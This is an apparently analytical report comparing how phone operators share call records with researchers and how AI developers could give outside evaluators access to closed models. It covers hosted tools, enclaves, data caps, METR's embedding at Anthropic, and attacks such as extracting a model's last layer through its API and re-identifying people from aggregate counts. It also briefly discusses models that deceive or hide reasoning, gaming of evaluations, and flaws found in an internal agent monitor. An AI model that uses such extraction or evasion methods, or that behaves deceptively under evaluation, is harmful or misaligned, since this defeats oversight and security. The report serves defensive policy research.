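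Better vetting and tracing codes would lower the risk, but they wouldn't let a company recover a leaked copy. It seems sensible for a company to share a model's weights only if it could accept their becoming public. This rule would exclude models that are kept safe mainly by the company monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests, but it would allow many older or weaker models whose abilities are already widely available.

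The closest thing to a coarsened copy may be a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta made its open Glimmer models this way from Muse Spark, a larger model that it had kept closed. A distilled model is useful, and releasing it gives away less than releasing the original would. Orange's samples were at least real records of the people researchers wanted to understand, but a distilled model has its own weights and internal calculations, so a researcher who studies it learns mainly about the smaller model.

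### How far open-weight models can stand in

One could argue that researchers don't need copies of closed models, because anyone can already download open-weight ones. This argument is strong for a lot of research. With an open-weight model, researchers can read and change activations, retrain the model, and let others repeat the experiment without asking a company, which might turn down a project because it could be embarrassing. Even Blumenthal and Hawley, who criticized Meta, accepted that full access to a model allows research that is harder to do on closed systems.

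Open-weight models are well suited to developing methods and answering general questions, such as how much retraining it takes to remove a model's refusals. They are less help with these questions about a closed frontier model:

- Whether that particular model deceives its users or hides its reasoning. Two companies may train their models on different data and reward different behaviour, so a result for one may not hold for the other.
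- What the most capable systems can do. Fortune notes that Meta's recent models have fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- What happened during training. A company can publish weights without its checkpoints or training records.
- Whether the company's monitoring works, which nobody can learn from a downloaded model.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on business decisions. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a clean break from the Llama family. Four months later Meta changed direction again, releasing Muse Glimmer and promising to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A research programme that relies on open-weight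 releases could lose its best material whenever a company changes strategy.

A method that works well on open-weight models still needs to be tested on the closed model it is meant for. Testing lie-detecting probes like those of Goyal and colleagues requires access to the closed model's activations.

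## Bringing the research to the owner's machines

Many projects with phone data keep the records on the operator's servers and have researchers send in their questions or code, so that researchers never have a copy they could leak. The GSMA's privacy guidelines specify that all processing should take place on the operator's premises, according to *Flowminder, FlowKit*, a GSMA case study of software that the association helped to fund. AI companies have begun to do something similar, though so far they have let in outside people more readily than outside software.

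### How FlowKit works

FlowKit is a free, open-source version of software that Flowminder had already been using to analyse call records. A typical installation works like this:

1. The operator's engineers install FlowKit in the operator's data centre, behind the firewall that blocks unapproved connections. An outside team can also do this if it meets the operator's security requirements, as Power, Thom and colleagues explain in *FlowKit*.
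2. The operator replaces each phone number with a code. The same number always gets the same code, so FlowKit can still follow one SIM card from day to day.
3. FlowKit collects new records as the operator makes them available, checks their quality and runs the first stages of the analysis automatically.
4. An analyst with the operator's approval sends a request through an API, an interface that accepts set kinds of request. The operator decides what each analyst may see, and the API logs all the processing.
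5. FlowKit does the calculation on the operator's server and returns an aggregate.

Suppose a storm hits the hillside suburb where the invented subscriber lives, and the subscriber's phone starts connecting through towers in an inland town. FlowKit compares these connections with those from the weeks before the storm and adds one to the count of people who have moved from the suburb to the town. The relief agency receives only the total, say 412, and never any individual's movements. It can ask again a week later to see how many people have gone home.

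The GSMA reports that FlowKit cut the time to produce usable results from an average of eleven days to three or four. (The same case study gives the saving as six days, though these figures imply seven or eight.) The figures apply only where the operator has already installed the software. Much of the saving probably comes from doing the slow work of loading and checking pre-disaster records in advance.

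Installing software early also helps in unexpected emergencies. Vodafone Ghana installed FlowKit in 2019 for a project with the national statistics office. When COVID-19 arrived the next year, the partners could track how movement changed after the government closed schools and banned public gatherings, and again as it lifted the lockdown in parts of Accra and Kumasi.

By March 2022, FlowKit was running in five countries: Ghana, Haiti, Namibia, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That is a small number for free software, and Flowminder says it has worked in 18 countries. Flowminder lists several obstacles that software can't remove, including complicated approval procedures, operators with too few staff to manage the data, and the lack of a financial incentive to keep sharing it.

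FlowKit makes it easier for an operator to check what it is agreeing to. The operator's engineers can read the code and try a demonstration version with practice data before giving it access to any customer records. Digicel, an operator in Haiti, installed this version without help. The GSMA considers such trials important because they shorten the technical review an operator does before approving the full version.

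### Letting the operator run the code

A World Bank team used a simpler arrangement during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team packaged its analysis code in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run the same way on different computers. The operator's staff ran the container on the call records and sent back the aggregates.

This requires less trust than FlowKit, because no outsider needs an account on the operator's system. But it also makes mistakes harder to fix. If the program fails because one operator records times in an unusual format, the researchers can't look at the records to find out why. They have to ask the operator's staff to describe the error, then change the code and send it again. Each round takes engineers away from other work.

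### OPAL and its local committees

OPAL, short for Open Algorithms, took the same idea further by having people vet the questions as well as the code. Users of this question-and-answer system would choose from a bank of approved algorithms. A group that included the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, and the operators Orange and Telefónica developed OPAL in 2017, with support from the French Development Agency and the Hewlett Foundation. The partners piloted it in Senegal with Orange's subsidiary Sonatel and in Colombia with Telefónica.

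OPAL also gave a local committee a say in which uses were acceptable. Software can block a result that covers only three people, but a person has to decide whether a government should know how many people travel to a particular mosque each Friday. People who know the country are better placed to see the danger in such a request than a programmer in Boston or London.

In early 2020 OPAL's founders asked Flowminder to lead the work with mobile operators. Flowminder built its version on FlowKit, starting with Digicel in Haiti. The founders moved to an advisory board, and Flowminder made the final decisions. Flowminder planned a national committee in each country, with members from civil society, to check that the programme's outputs were fair and ethical. The committee would also help to find new users and uses. This second role gives members a reason to approve work, which seems unwise for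 a committee that is supposed to reject it when necessary.

Under Flowminder's plan, approved outsiders would also use a web platform to look up statistics that FlowKit had already produced. Three months of Haitian data from the pandemic would be free, but users would pay for more recent estimates so that the programme would depend less on donors. This moves OPAL from question-and-answer towards pre-computed indicators, two of the four models described by de Montjoye and colleagues. Ready-made statistics are easier to check and to sell, but a user with an unusual question may not find the answer among them.

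### Running experiments on hosted weights

The closest equivalent to FlowKit for models is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded research service in the United States. It keeps large models on its own servers and lets researchers run white-box experiments on them remotely.

A researcher writes a short program that specifies where to read or change the model's calculation. For example, the program might have the server process a sentence, save the activations at layer 40, set some of them to zero, and return the probabilities for the next word. In the simple layer described earlier, h = f(Wx), the researcher can read h or replace it and see how that affects the rest of the calculation, while the weights W stay on the server. This gives researchers much more freedom than FlowKit, which limits them to set kinds of request.

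So far the service has hosted open-weight models. It saves researchers from buying expensive hardware, but its success is weak evidence that it is secure, because anyone can download those weights.

A developer that used such a tool for a closed model would have to limit what the tool returns. Suppose that f changes nothing, so that h = Wx, and that the researcher can set x freely. If the first number in x is 1 and the rest are 0, then h is the first column of W. Doing the same for every position reveals the whole grid, so a layer with 10,000 inputs would take 10,000 requests. But a thief has to download as many numbers as W contains, so a cap on the amount of returned data should stop this attack early. Real layers are more complicated, but RUSI cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others who stole part of a commercial language model.

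The researcher, by contrast, worries about whether the server ran the right model at all. Goyal and colleagues describe a developer who cheats by answering one query with the response to another. A developer could also cheat this way through a hosted tool.

### Hardware that keeps both sides' secrets

A secure enclave can help with that. It is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts what it is working on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. For a model test, it would work roughly as follows:

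1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program and inspect its code.
2. The developer supplies the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the test questions.
3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the agreed program and releases its decryption key only if the two match.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and returns only what both sides agreed to reveal, such as a score.

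This arrangement hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Projects that use phone data have had little need to hide the questions, because a question such as how many people left a city isn't secret. In AI, hiding them can matter a lot, because a developer that saw a test in advance could train its model to pass, and a set of questions about biological weapons may itself be dangerous to share.

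RUSI recommends enclaves for protecting weights from theft and sensitive material from accidental exposure. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker. The fingerprint can prove which program ran, and the two sides can fingerprint the weights too, but neither check proves that customers are using the same model. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than exploration, because researchers who can't look around inside one will find only what they thought to ask for.

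### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Keeping a model on the developer's machines protects it from some dangers more than others. RUSI tried to set out these dangers in a May 2026 paper, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project, although RUSI states that the paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views.

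The matrix sets each kind of access against each kind of risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Low" means that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the project |
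|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Read its internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Not rated |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

RUSI based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and calls them indicative. They are more useful for comparing kinds of access than for estimating how likely a theft is. RUSI concludes that permission to change a model's internals carries the highest risk overall, and that even plain querying carries some risk.

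Keeping the work on the developer's machines helps most with theft. An evaluator who reads activations through a tool that blocks exports can't take the weights. This arrangement helps much less with tampering, because an evaluator can change the model without removing it from those machines. To contain any changes, the developer would have to give each project its own copy of the model and keep customers and other projects from using it.

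The last row is a reason to give researchers a tool rather than an account on the servers that run it. RUSI describes infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke, and few white-box experiments should need it if the tool works properly.

Stolen logins are a danger in all of these arrangements. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the digital keys of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. The companies had kept the data in their own accounts, but they had given a trusted outsider access to it. RUSI's remedies, which matter as much for a phone operator as for an AI company, are mostly ordinary ones, such as physical security keys, logins that expire automatically and a check for forgotten accounts when a project ends.

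### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 that places outside researchers inside the company. Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

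That comparison doesn't make clear exactly what the team can access. A risk assessment team would presumably need test results, raw reasoning and monitoring logs, but might not need the weights. The categories of information that Anthropic can remove from METR's published work are clearer, and include customer data, confidential legal advice and information about the architecture of its models.

One product of METR's time there is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and lasted eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work. METR held around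 fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

No hosted tool could have answered that question, because much of the evidence was in business records and in what staff knew. The same is true of questions about a company's safeguards. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its working systems, and that METR has not verified this.

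Company laptops seem to be becoming normal in this work. METR also used them when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and read thousands of logs, as IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

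### Depending on the owner

All of these arrangements make researchers depend on the organisation that owns the asset. An operator has to keep its servers running and find staff to deal with problems. In RUSI's list of protections, the developer is responsible for every technical control, from enclaves to expiring logins. If the developer builds these controls badly or has no time to maintain them, the research stops.

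The owner can also change its mind partway through. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion, so Anthropic can't have been reacting to a bad result, but the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators resemble those examiners more in their desks and laptops than in their powers, because a bank can't cancel part of an examination.

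Outside researchers may even analyse their data with the company's own tools. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models, and METR spent them mostly on analysing data, presumably with Anthropic's Claude models. That is probably harmless for sorting staffing figures, but much less so if an evaluator asks a model to judge whether that same model has been deceptive.

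Researchers also have to work where the owner can watch them. FlowKit's log protects subscribers, and an operator that reads it learns little more than which districts interest a relief agency. RUSI recommends that AI developers record evaluators' sessions and review the pattern of their queries, which is a sensible way to catch theft. But a developer can also learn from those records what an evaluator suspects. If a researcher spends a week testing whether a model hides its mistakes from users, the developer could train the model to behave well on the researcher's examples before the report comes out, while leaving the wider problem in place.

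This is a serious weakness, and operators' experience is little help here, because relief agencies weren't investigating the operators. A developer could let only its security staff read the logs, or store them with an outside organisation that opens them when there are signs of theft. Enclaves give stronger protection, but only for tests that can run inside them. None of these measures would stop a company from noticing whom its visitors interview.

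On-site work is also difficult to repeat. A second team can't easily redo fifteen conversations with Anthropic's staff the way it can rerun a program on a hosted model and compare the results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

### The design that carries over best

The FlowKit design seems the best one to copy for experiments on models. The owner installs open-source software before anyone urgently needs it, the asset stays where it is, and approved researchers send in requests that others can later repeat. A developer of closed models could do this by running something like the National Deep Inference Fabric's software on its own machines.

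Using this approach for frontier models would require two changes. Researchers would need to write their own experiments, because a fixed menu would exclude many of the most useful ones. Each project would also need a separate copy of the model.

The World Bank's container suits narrower tasks, such as running an evaluator's grading program over a developer's training records. Enclaves suit tests that the evaluator has to keep secret. There seems to be no good substitute for people on site when the questions are about a company's conduct, or when nobody yet knows what to ask, but they are too expensive to use for experiments that a program could run.

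Developers have little experience giving outsiders hosted white-box access, but FlowKit's demonstration version suggests a cautious way to start. A developer could first install the tool with an open-weight model, let its security staff and a few outside researchers try to break the tool, and switch to a closed model after fixing the problems they found.

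## Checking what leaves the secure environment

Keeping call records on an operator's server doesn't protect subscribers if the results that leave the server identify them. The simplest precaution is to withhold figures that cover only a few people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Bank team that sent its code to operators removed any figure covering 15 or fewer SIM cards and marked it as missing. There is no standard threshold. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use 15 for cancer statistics and California's education department uses 10, according to *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023).

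### Why hiding small counts is not enough

A rule like this stops the most obvious leaks, such as a count showing that two people travelled from one village to a border town on Tuesday.

The rule can fail when someone compares two answers. Suppose an analyst asks how many subscribers spent Tuesday night in the hillside suburb, and the answer is 40. The analyst then asks again, leaving out anyone who works at the harbour and was near the stadium at three on Saturday, a description that fits only one person. The answer is 39. Both numbers pass the threshold, but together they show that this person spent Tuesday night in the suburb. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because answers of 4,000 and 3,999 would reveal the same thing.

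Published tables can have the same weakness. If a province reports 500 arrivals and the published district figures add up to 492, the one missing district must have had 8. Withholding a second district's figure would prevent the subtraction, but readers would lose another useful figure.

### What researchers have recovered from totals

In *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017), Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro tested whether hourly visitor counts reveal that a particular person is in the data. They used four weeks of journeys by the 10,000 most-used Oyster cards (London's prepaid travel cards) and three weeks of movements by 534 San Francisco taxis. For each of 150 targets per dataset, they added up the movements of random groups with and without the target, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of total apart. They scored the classifier on the same scale as Goyal and colleagues'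 probes, where random guessing scores 0.5.

In one test, the attacker knew where 1,100 of the London travellers, including the target, had been that week. The best classifier's score averaged 0.99 for groups of 10 people and 0.83 for groups of 100, but was closer to guessing for groups of 1,000. In another test, the attacker had earlier totals for the same groups and knew which groups included the target. The score reached 0.99 even for groups of 9,500, because commuters repeat their journeys. Taxis, which go wherever their passengers ask, were much harder to detect, with an average score of 0.57 for groups of 500.

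The second test gives the attacker a lot of outside information. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) calls this unrealistic because nobody would have a reason to publish whether a given person was in a group. But the paper also describes an attack that doesn't need such information.

Knowing that someone is in a dataset is often harmless. If a mobile operator serves half the country, being in its data reveals little more than which SIM card a person bought. Being in the data matters more when the people in it share something sensitive. Pyrgelis and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's patients, and a relief agency's equivalent might be a count of people who fled a besieged town.

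Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, went further and rebuilt individual trails from totals. They started with the number of people at each phone tower in a major Chinese city every half hour, and worked in three steps:

1. At night most people stay in one place, so they linked each person at a tower to the same tower, or the nearest available one, in the next half hour.
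2. By day they assumed that a person who was moving would continue at about the same speed and in the same direction.
3. They joined each day's trail to the next day's trail that visited the most similar places.

This method recovered 73% of the points in the trails of 100,000 phone subscribers over a week, and 91% for 15,500 users of a mobile app over two weeks. When Xu and colleagues replaced towers with districts of about 100 towers each, the recovery rate rose to 89%, probably because people's movements are easier to predict at that scale. But the trails became harder to connect to a name. The two most-visited places were enough to single out 95% of the trails recovered from tower data, compared with 62% of those recovered from district data.

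These figures probably overstate the danger to a typical humanitarian project. Xu and colleagues scored each recovered trail against the real trail it most resembled, which an attacker couldn't do. In a separate test of group size, accuracy fell from 99% with 1,000 people to around 50% with 100,000, so 73% is probably the upper end for a dataset that large. They also used exact counts, however small. With 100,000 people spread over more than 8,000 towers, the average count was below 13, so the World Bank's rule would have removed many of the counts. The attack is a good reason not to release half-hourly tower counts, but a weaker reason to withhold daily flows between districts.

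### A query system that added noise

A system can also add random error to its answers. Diffix, a commercial product that sits between an analyst and a database, slightly alters each count and rejects counts below about four. Its maker reported working with the operator Telefónica, among others. Diffix allowed unlimited questions, which is risky with ordinary random noise because an analyst can repeat a question and average the errors away. Its noise was therefore "sticky", meaning that the same question always got the same error. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a description of the system by its designers, explains that part of the noise also depended on which people the answer covered, which was meant to stop the trick with 40 and 39.

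Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, turned that feature into a leak. Suppose an attacker knows six times and places where the invented subscriber was, and wants to know whether this person also visited a clinic. The attacker asks for two counts:

- people who match five of the six facts and did not visit the clinic;
- the same people, leaving out anyone who matches the sixth fact.

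If the subscriber visited the clinic, neither count includes them, so both cover the same people. If not, the counts differ by one person. The attacker then repeats both questions with extra conditions that change the noise but not who is counted, such as "not aged 15" in a question about 23-year-olds. If the two counts cover the same people, the noise changes by the same amount in both, so the gap between them stays steady. Otherwise, the gap varies.

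Gadotti and colleagues ran this attack on their own copy of the published design. On synthetic phone records for two million people, they inferred the secret correctly 91% of the time when they knew six points per person. On three datasets about income and credit, accuracy was between 93% and 97% for the people the attack could target. The attack took a median of 304 questions per person. Another version needed at most 32 questions and reached 92% accuracy, but it worked on only 55% of people.

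The weakness came partly from the noise itself and partly from letting analysts write almost any query. Gadotti and colleagues suggest allowing fewer kinds of condition, making analysts log in, watching for suspicious series of queries, and charging for each query. FlowKit already limits and logs requests, so this attack would probably be much harder there.

### Noise with a budget

Differential privacy limits how much any result may depend on one person. If two datasets are identical except for one person's records, the probability of any result with one dataset must be at most e^ε times its probability with the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so including a person's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

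For a simple count, which one person can change by at most 1, a system can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the scale and the average error are both 10. The true counts of 40 and 39 might come out as 33 and 51, and someone comparing them would learn almost nothing about the missing person.

The protection weakens with every answer. Twenty answers at ε = 0.1 add up to an ε of 2, and e² is about 7.4, so the full set of answers could be up to 7.4 times as likely with the person's data as without it. The system has to keep a running total and stop answering when it reaches an agreed limit. Diffix's designers hoped to avoid that limit, but the attack on their system suggests why it is needed.

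An error of 10 barely matters in a count of 4,000, but it is a quarter of a count of 40. Kohli and colleagues measured the effect of such errors using call records from about seven million people in Afghanistan over 305 days. They simulated an epidemic and compared the decisions a government would make each day using exact travel figures with those it would make using noisy ones, assuming it would impose restrictions wherever estimated infection reached 20%.

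| ε | Same decision, using provinces | Same decision, using districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
| 1.0 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

The ranges cover outbreaks that started in different places, and results were better for one in Kabul, where about 18,600 trips began each day, than for one in Hirat, where about 3,700 did. Finding the main destinations of displaced people was easier. In simulations based on the 2015 battle of Kunduz and a 2008 earthquake in Rwanda, the noisy data gave the top three destinations with 90% to 100% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

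Kohli and colleagues also hid small counts, which made their estimates of total displacement 3% to 8% too low at that setting. Local errors can be large even when the error in the total is small, because the smallest flows disappear. A remote district that took in a dozen families could drop out of the figures, so it seems important to mark hidden counts as missing rather than zero, as the World Bank did.

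The budget can also grow large over a long project. The version tested here protected single trips, so a person's total depends on how often they travel. The average Afghan subscriber made 14 trips between provinces in the 305 days. At ε = 0.5 these add up to 7, which allows a factor of about 1,100 by the formula above. For trips between districts the total was 26, which makes the formal guarantee very weak. Large totals are common in practice. Google's public mobility reports during the pandemic used 2.64 a day, which would come to about 805 over the same period.

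These totals describe the worst case, and real attacks may achieve far less. When Kohli and colleagues tried Pyrgelis and colleagues' attack on the exact Afghan figures, it scored only 0.62 to 0.63. Adding noise lowered the score by at most 3%. For national travel figures, then, noise seems to offer modest extra protection against known attacks and some protection against unknown ones.

Detailed figures over time are harder to protect. In Pyrgelis and colleagues' data, a London traveller could appear in as many as 207 hourly station counts in one week, so the noise added to the counts had to be large enough to hide all 207 appearances. At ε = 1, the simplest method produced errors averaging about 80 times the true count. A method designed for such data cut the average error to 40% of the true count, but protected privacy less well.

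### What a model's answers reveal about its weights

AI developers have a related problem, because a model's outputs can reveal something about its weights. A model's last layer calculates a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary from a list of a few thousand numbers. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, but their scores contain only a few thousand separate pieces of information.

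A tiny model makes this easier to picture. Suppose it knows three words and its last layer receives two numbers. Each reply gives three scores, which can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. Because the scores are computed from only two numbers, all the points lie on one flat plane. Someone who collects enough points can see that they lie on a plane and infer that the hidden layer is two numbers wide. The tilt of the plane also gives information about the last layer's weights.

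Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this idea on OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. The interface returned only some probabilities, but it also let customers make chosen words more or less likely, which was enough to reconstruct all the scores. For under $20, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, apart from an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers that no one can undo from outputs alone. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the last layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness.

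The stolen layer is a small part of a model and is not useful by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical consequences. Still, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Later work suggests that they reduced the leak but did not stop it. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an interface that reveals only the probability of each word the model chose. From those probabilities and the model's response time, they estimated the size of 32 open-weight models. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. Their estimates of the number of layers and of weights were off by roughly half, even for models with at least three billion weights.

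That estimate is rough, and getting it typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $1 per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues did not try the method on a commercial service. Still, a filter that inspects the content of replies would miss a leak through their timing. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes one layer deeper and shows that outputs can sometimes reveal a narrow point in the calculation below the last layer.

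Some services remain less strict than others. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as still returning the five most likely words with their probabilities. This information alone wouldn't be enough for the 2024 attack, which also relied on customers' ability to adjust the scores.

Companies can limit customers' access to detailed probabilities because few customers need them, but researchers often do. Charnock and colleagues' second access level includes these probabilities, so a developer that grants it reopens a channel it has closed to everyone else.

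Adding noise is less promising for model outputs than for call records. Differential privacy works because each person contributes little to a total, so a small error can hide any one person's contribution. Every output of a model depends on the same weights, so an attacker can keep collecting outputs until the pattern is detectable despite the noise. Carlini and colleagues expected that enough noise would prevent their attack, but warned that it could make the model less useful. A developer could instead limit how many full lists of probabilities leave its machines, and let researchers analyse the rest on those machines.

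### Limits on how much can leave

Capping outgoing data is a cruder check that suits model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described limits on the rate of outgoing network traffic, meant to slow an attacker enough that the company would notice before the theft was complete. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until they worked even against an attacker who had broken into much of its network.

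The effect on research depends on what researchers want to take out. A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte (TB). If it has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte activations for every token, the activations for one token take up 100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 million bytes, or 2 MB. Recording the activations for a million tokens, about as much text as several long novels, would take 2 TB, twice the size of the model.

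The table shows how long exports would take under a hypothetical cap of 10 GB a day. The phone figures assume 50 bytes per call record and four bytes per count.

| What leaves | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Three billion call records | 150 GB | 15 days |
| Daily flows between 400 districts for a year | 0.2 GB | About half an hour |
| The model's weights | 1 TB | 100 days |
| All activations for a million tokens | 2 TB | 200 days |
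| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 20 GB | 2 days |
| 10,000 full lists of word probabilities | 2 GB | About 5 hours |
| A million tokens of text | 4 MB | Under a minute |

A tight cap on how much data can leave the secure environment does little harm to relief agencies using phone data, because the results they need are far smaller than the underlying records. The same cap would stop some legitimate research on models as well as theft.

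*Gemma Scope* (2024) shows how large these files become in real research. The project trained small networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. Storing the activations from one point in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B for eight billion tokens took about 100 TiB (roughly 110 TB). That is some 6,000 times the size of the model itself, which would fit in about 18 GB at two bytes per weight. The activations from all the points studied in two models took about 17 PiB, more than 170 times as much as those from the single point.

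Nobody could do that work through a narrow connection. The researchers would have to train their networks on the developer's machines and take out only the results. Smaller studies would have less trouble. Someone who needs one layer's activations for a single token in each of 3,000 transcripts would export 60 MB. A developer could also make exceptions to the cap for particular projects. Anthropic already uses two-party authorisation for security, and it would make sense to require a second person's approval for any large export.

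The last two rows of the table show the limits of this approach. The 10,000 lists of probabilities are about enough to recover the imaginary model's last layer, yet they take up only 0.2% as much space as its weights. Text takes up even less space, and with enough transcripts, someone could train another model to imitate this one. RUSI lists "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from model theft. A single page of text could also contain instructions for a weapon. A developer therefore has to check what an export contains as well as how big it is, and for text that means having a person or another model read it.

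### What researchers remember

Checks on files can't stop people from leaving with what they have learned. An analyst who works with nearly raw call records might notice that a politician's phone is regularly at an unexpected address overnight, and could tell a journalist without copying any records.

An AI company's most valuable secrets may be short enough to remember. An evaluator working inside the company might learn how it rewards its models during training, which approaches it has abandoned or when it plans its next release. A competitor might gain more from a few sentences about a training method than from terabytes of activations. Developers can withhold information that evaluators don't need, but a researcher investigating whether training rewarded deception has to know how the training worked.

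The attack on OpenAI's models is a small example. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data they had extracted but still knew the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They left it out of their paper because OpenAI asked them to, though no technical control would have stopped them from publishing it. Finlayson and colleagues made no such promise in their paper and published an estimate of about 4,096.

Contracts can forbid disclosure, and cooling-off rules can delay a move to a competitor, but neither can make an evaluator forget a method. Experience at one company also makes an evaluator better at assessing the next, and that general skill may be hard to separate from the first company's secrets.

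## Establishing legal authority and protecting the people in the records

The people in the records don't sign the contract that binds the company and the researchers, so someone else must have the authority to share information about them, and it isn't obvious who. Researchers, aid organisations and operators faced this problem during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, which killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

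### The Ebola dispute

Epidemiologists wanted call records to see how people travelled between infected districts and the rest of the region. *Containing the Ebola Outbreak*, a commentary published during the epidemic, argued that the records would help predict where the disease would spread and decide which places to deal with first. It called for protocols to let operators share data quickly in an emergency.

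The Economist's *Waiting on hold* (2014) describes the failed attempt to get the records. Flowminder had been talking to local operators, and the GSMA took the lead so that researchers could make a single joint request. Several UN agencies joined that summer. The effort collapsed after long discussions in September. The UN agencies turned to other problems, and the GSMA couldn't lead its own members. A small project in Liberia went ahead, but it analysed only aggregated data about calls to the country's Ebola helpline.

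The Economist thought privacy and commercial secrecy had played a part, but mainly blamed novelty. Nobody had used call records in an emergency like this, so it was hard to bring together people senior enough to decide. Haiti's cholera outbreak was a partial precedent, though it involved one country rather than three. An accompanying editorial, excerpted in The Living Library's *Ebola and big data*, called privacy "one excuse". It accepted that the worry was legitimate in countries that had recently emerged from civil war, but argued that anonymising and aggregating the data would ease it.

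Withholding the records may have led to deaths, as some people have since claimed, but there is little evidence that it did. Even the World Economic Forum's *Can mobile data help fight Ebola?* (2014), written by advocates of sharing such data, treated protective gear and trained medical staff as far higher priorities.

McDonald, in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same epidemic. He examined the use of call records in Liberia under privacy and property law. According to DataEthics' *New study*, he claims that many humanitarian organisations encourage data sharing that is illegal unless users consent or a government invokes emergency powers. He also objected on ethical grounds, in a passage quoted by Brugh (2016) in *Big data, ebola data, + responsible data*. He argued that disasters create an "implied social license for experimentation", and that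 advocates describe the possible benefits without examining the risks as carefully. In his view, combining phone records with untested models amounted to a public experiment on the people affected.

The two sides don't even agree on whether operators shared the records. The Economist reported that researchers couldn't get them, while Brugh writes about the people "whose records were shared". Timing may explain part of this, since The Economist was writing in October 2014 and at least one large release came later. According to *Anonymity Preserving IoT-Based COVID-19 and Other Infectious Disease Contact Tracing Model*, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, analysed 1.8 billion call records from three operators in Sierra Leone. The records dated from June and July 2015, well after the epidemic's peak.

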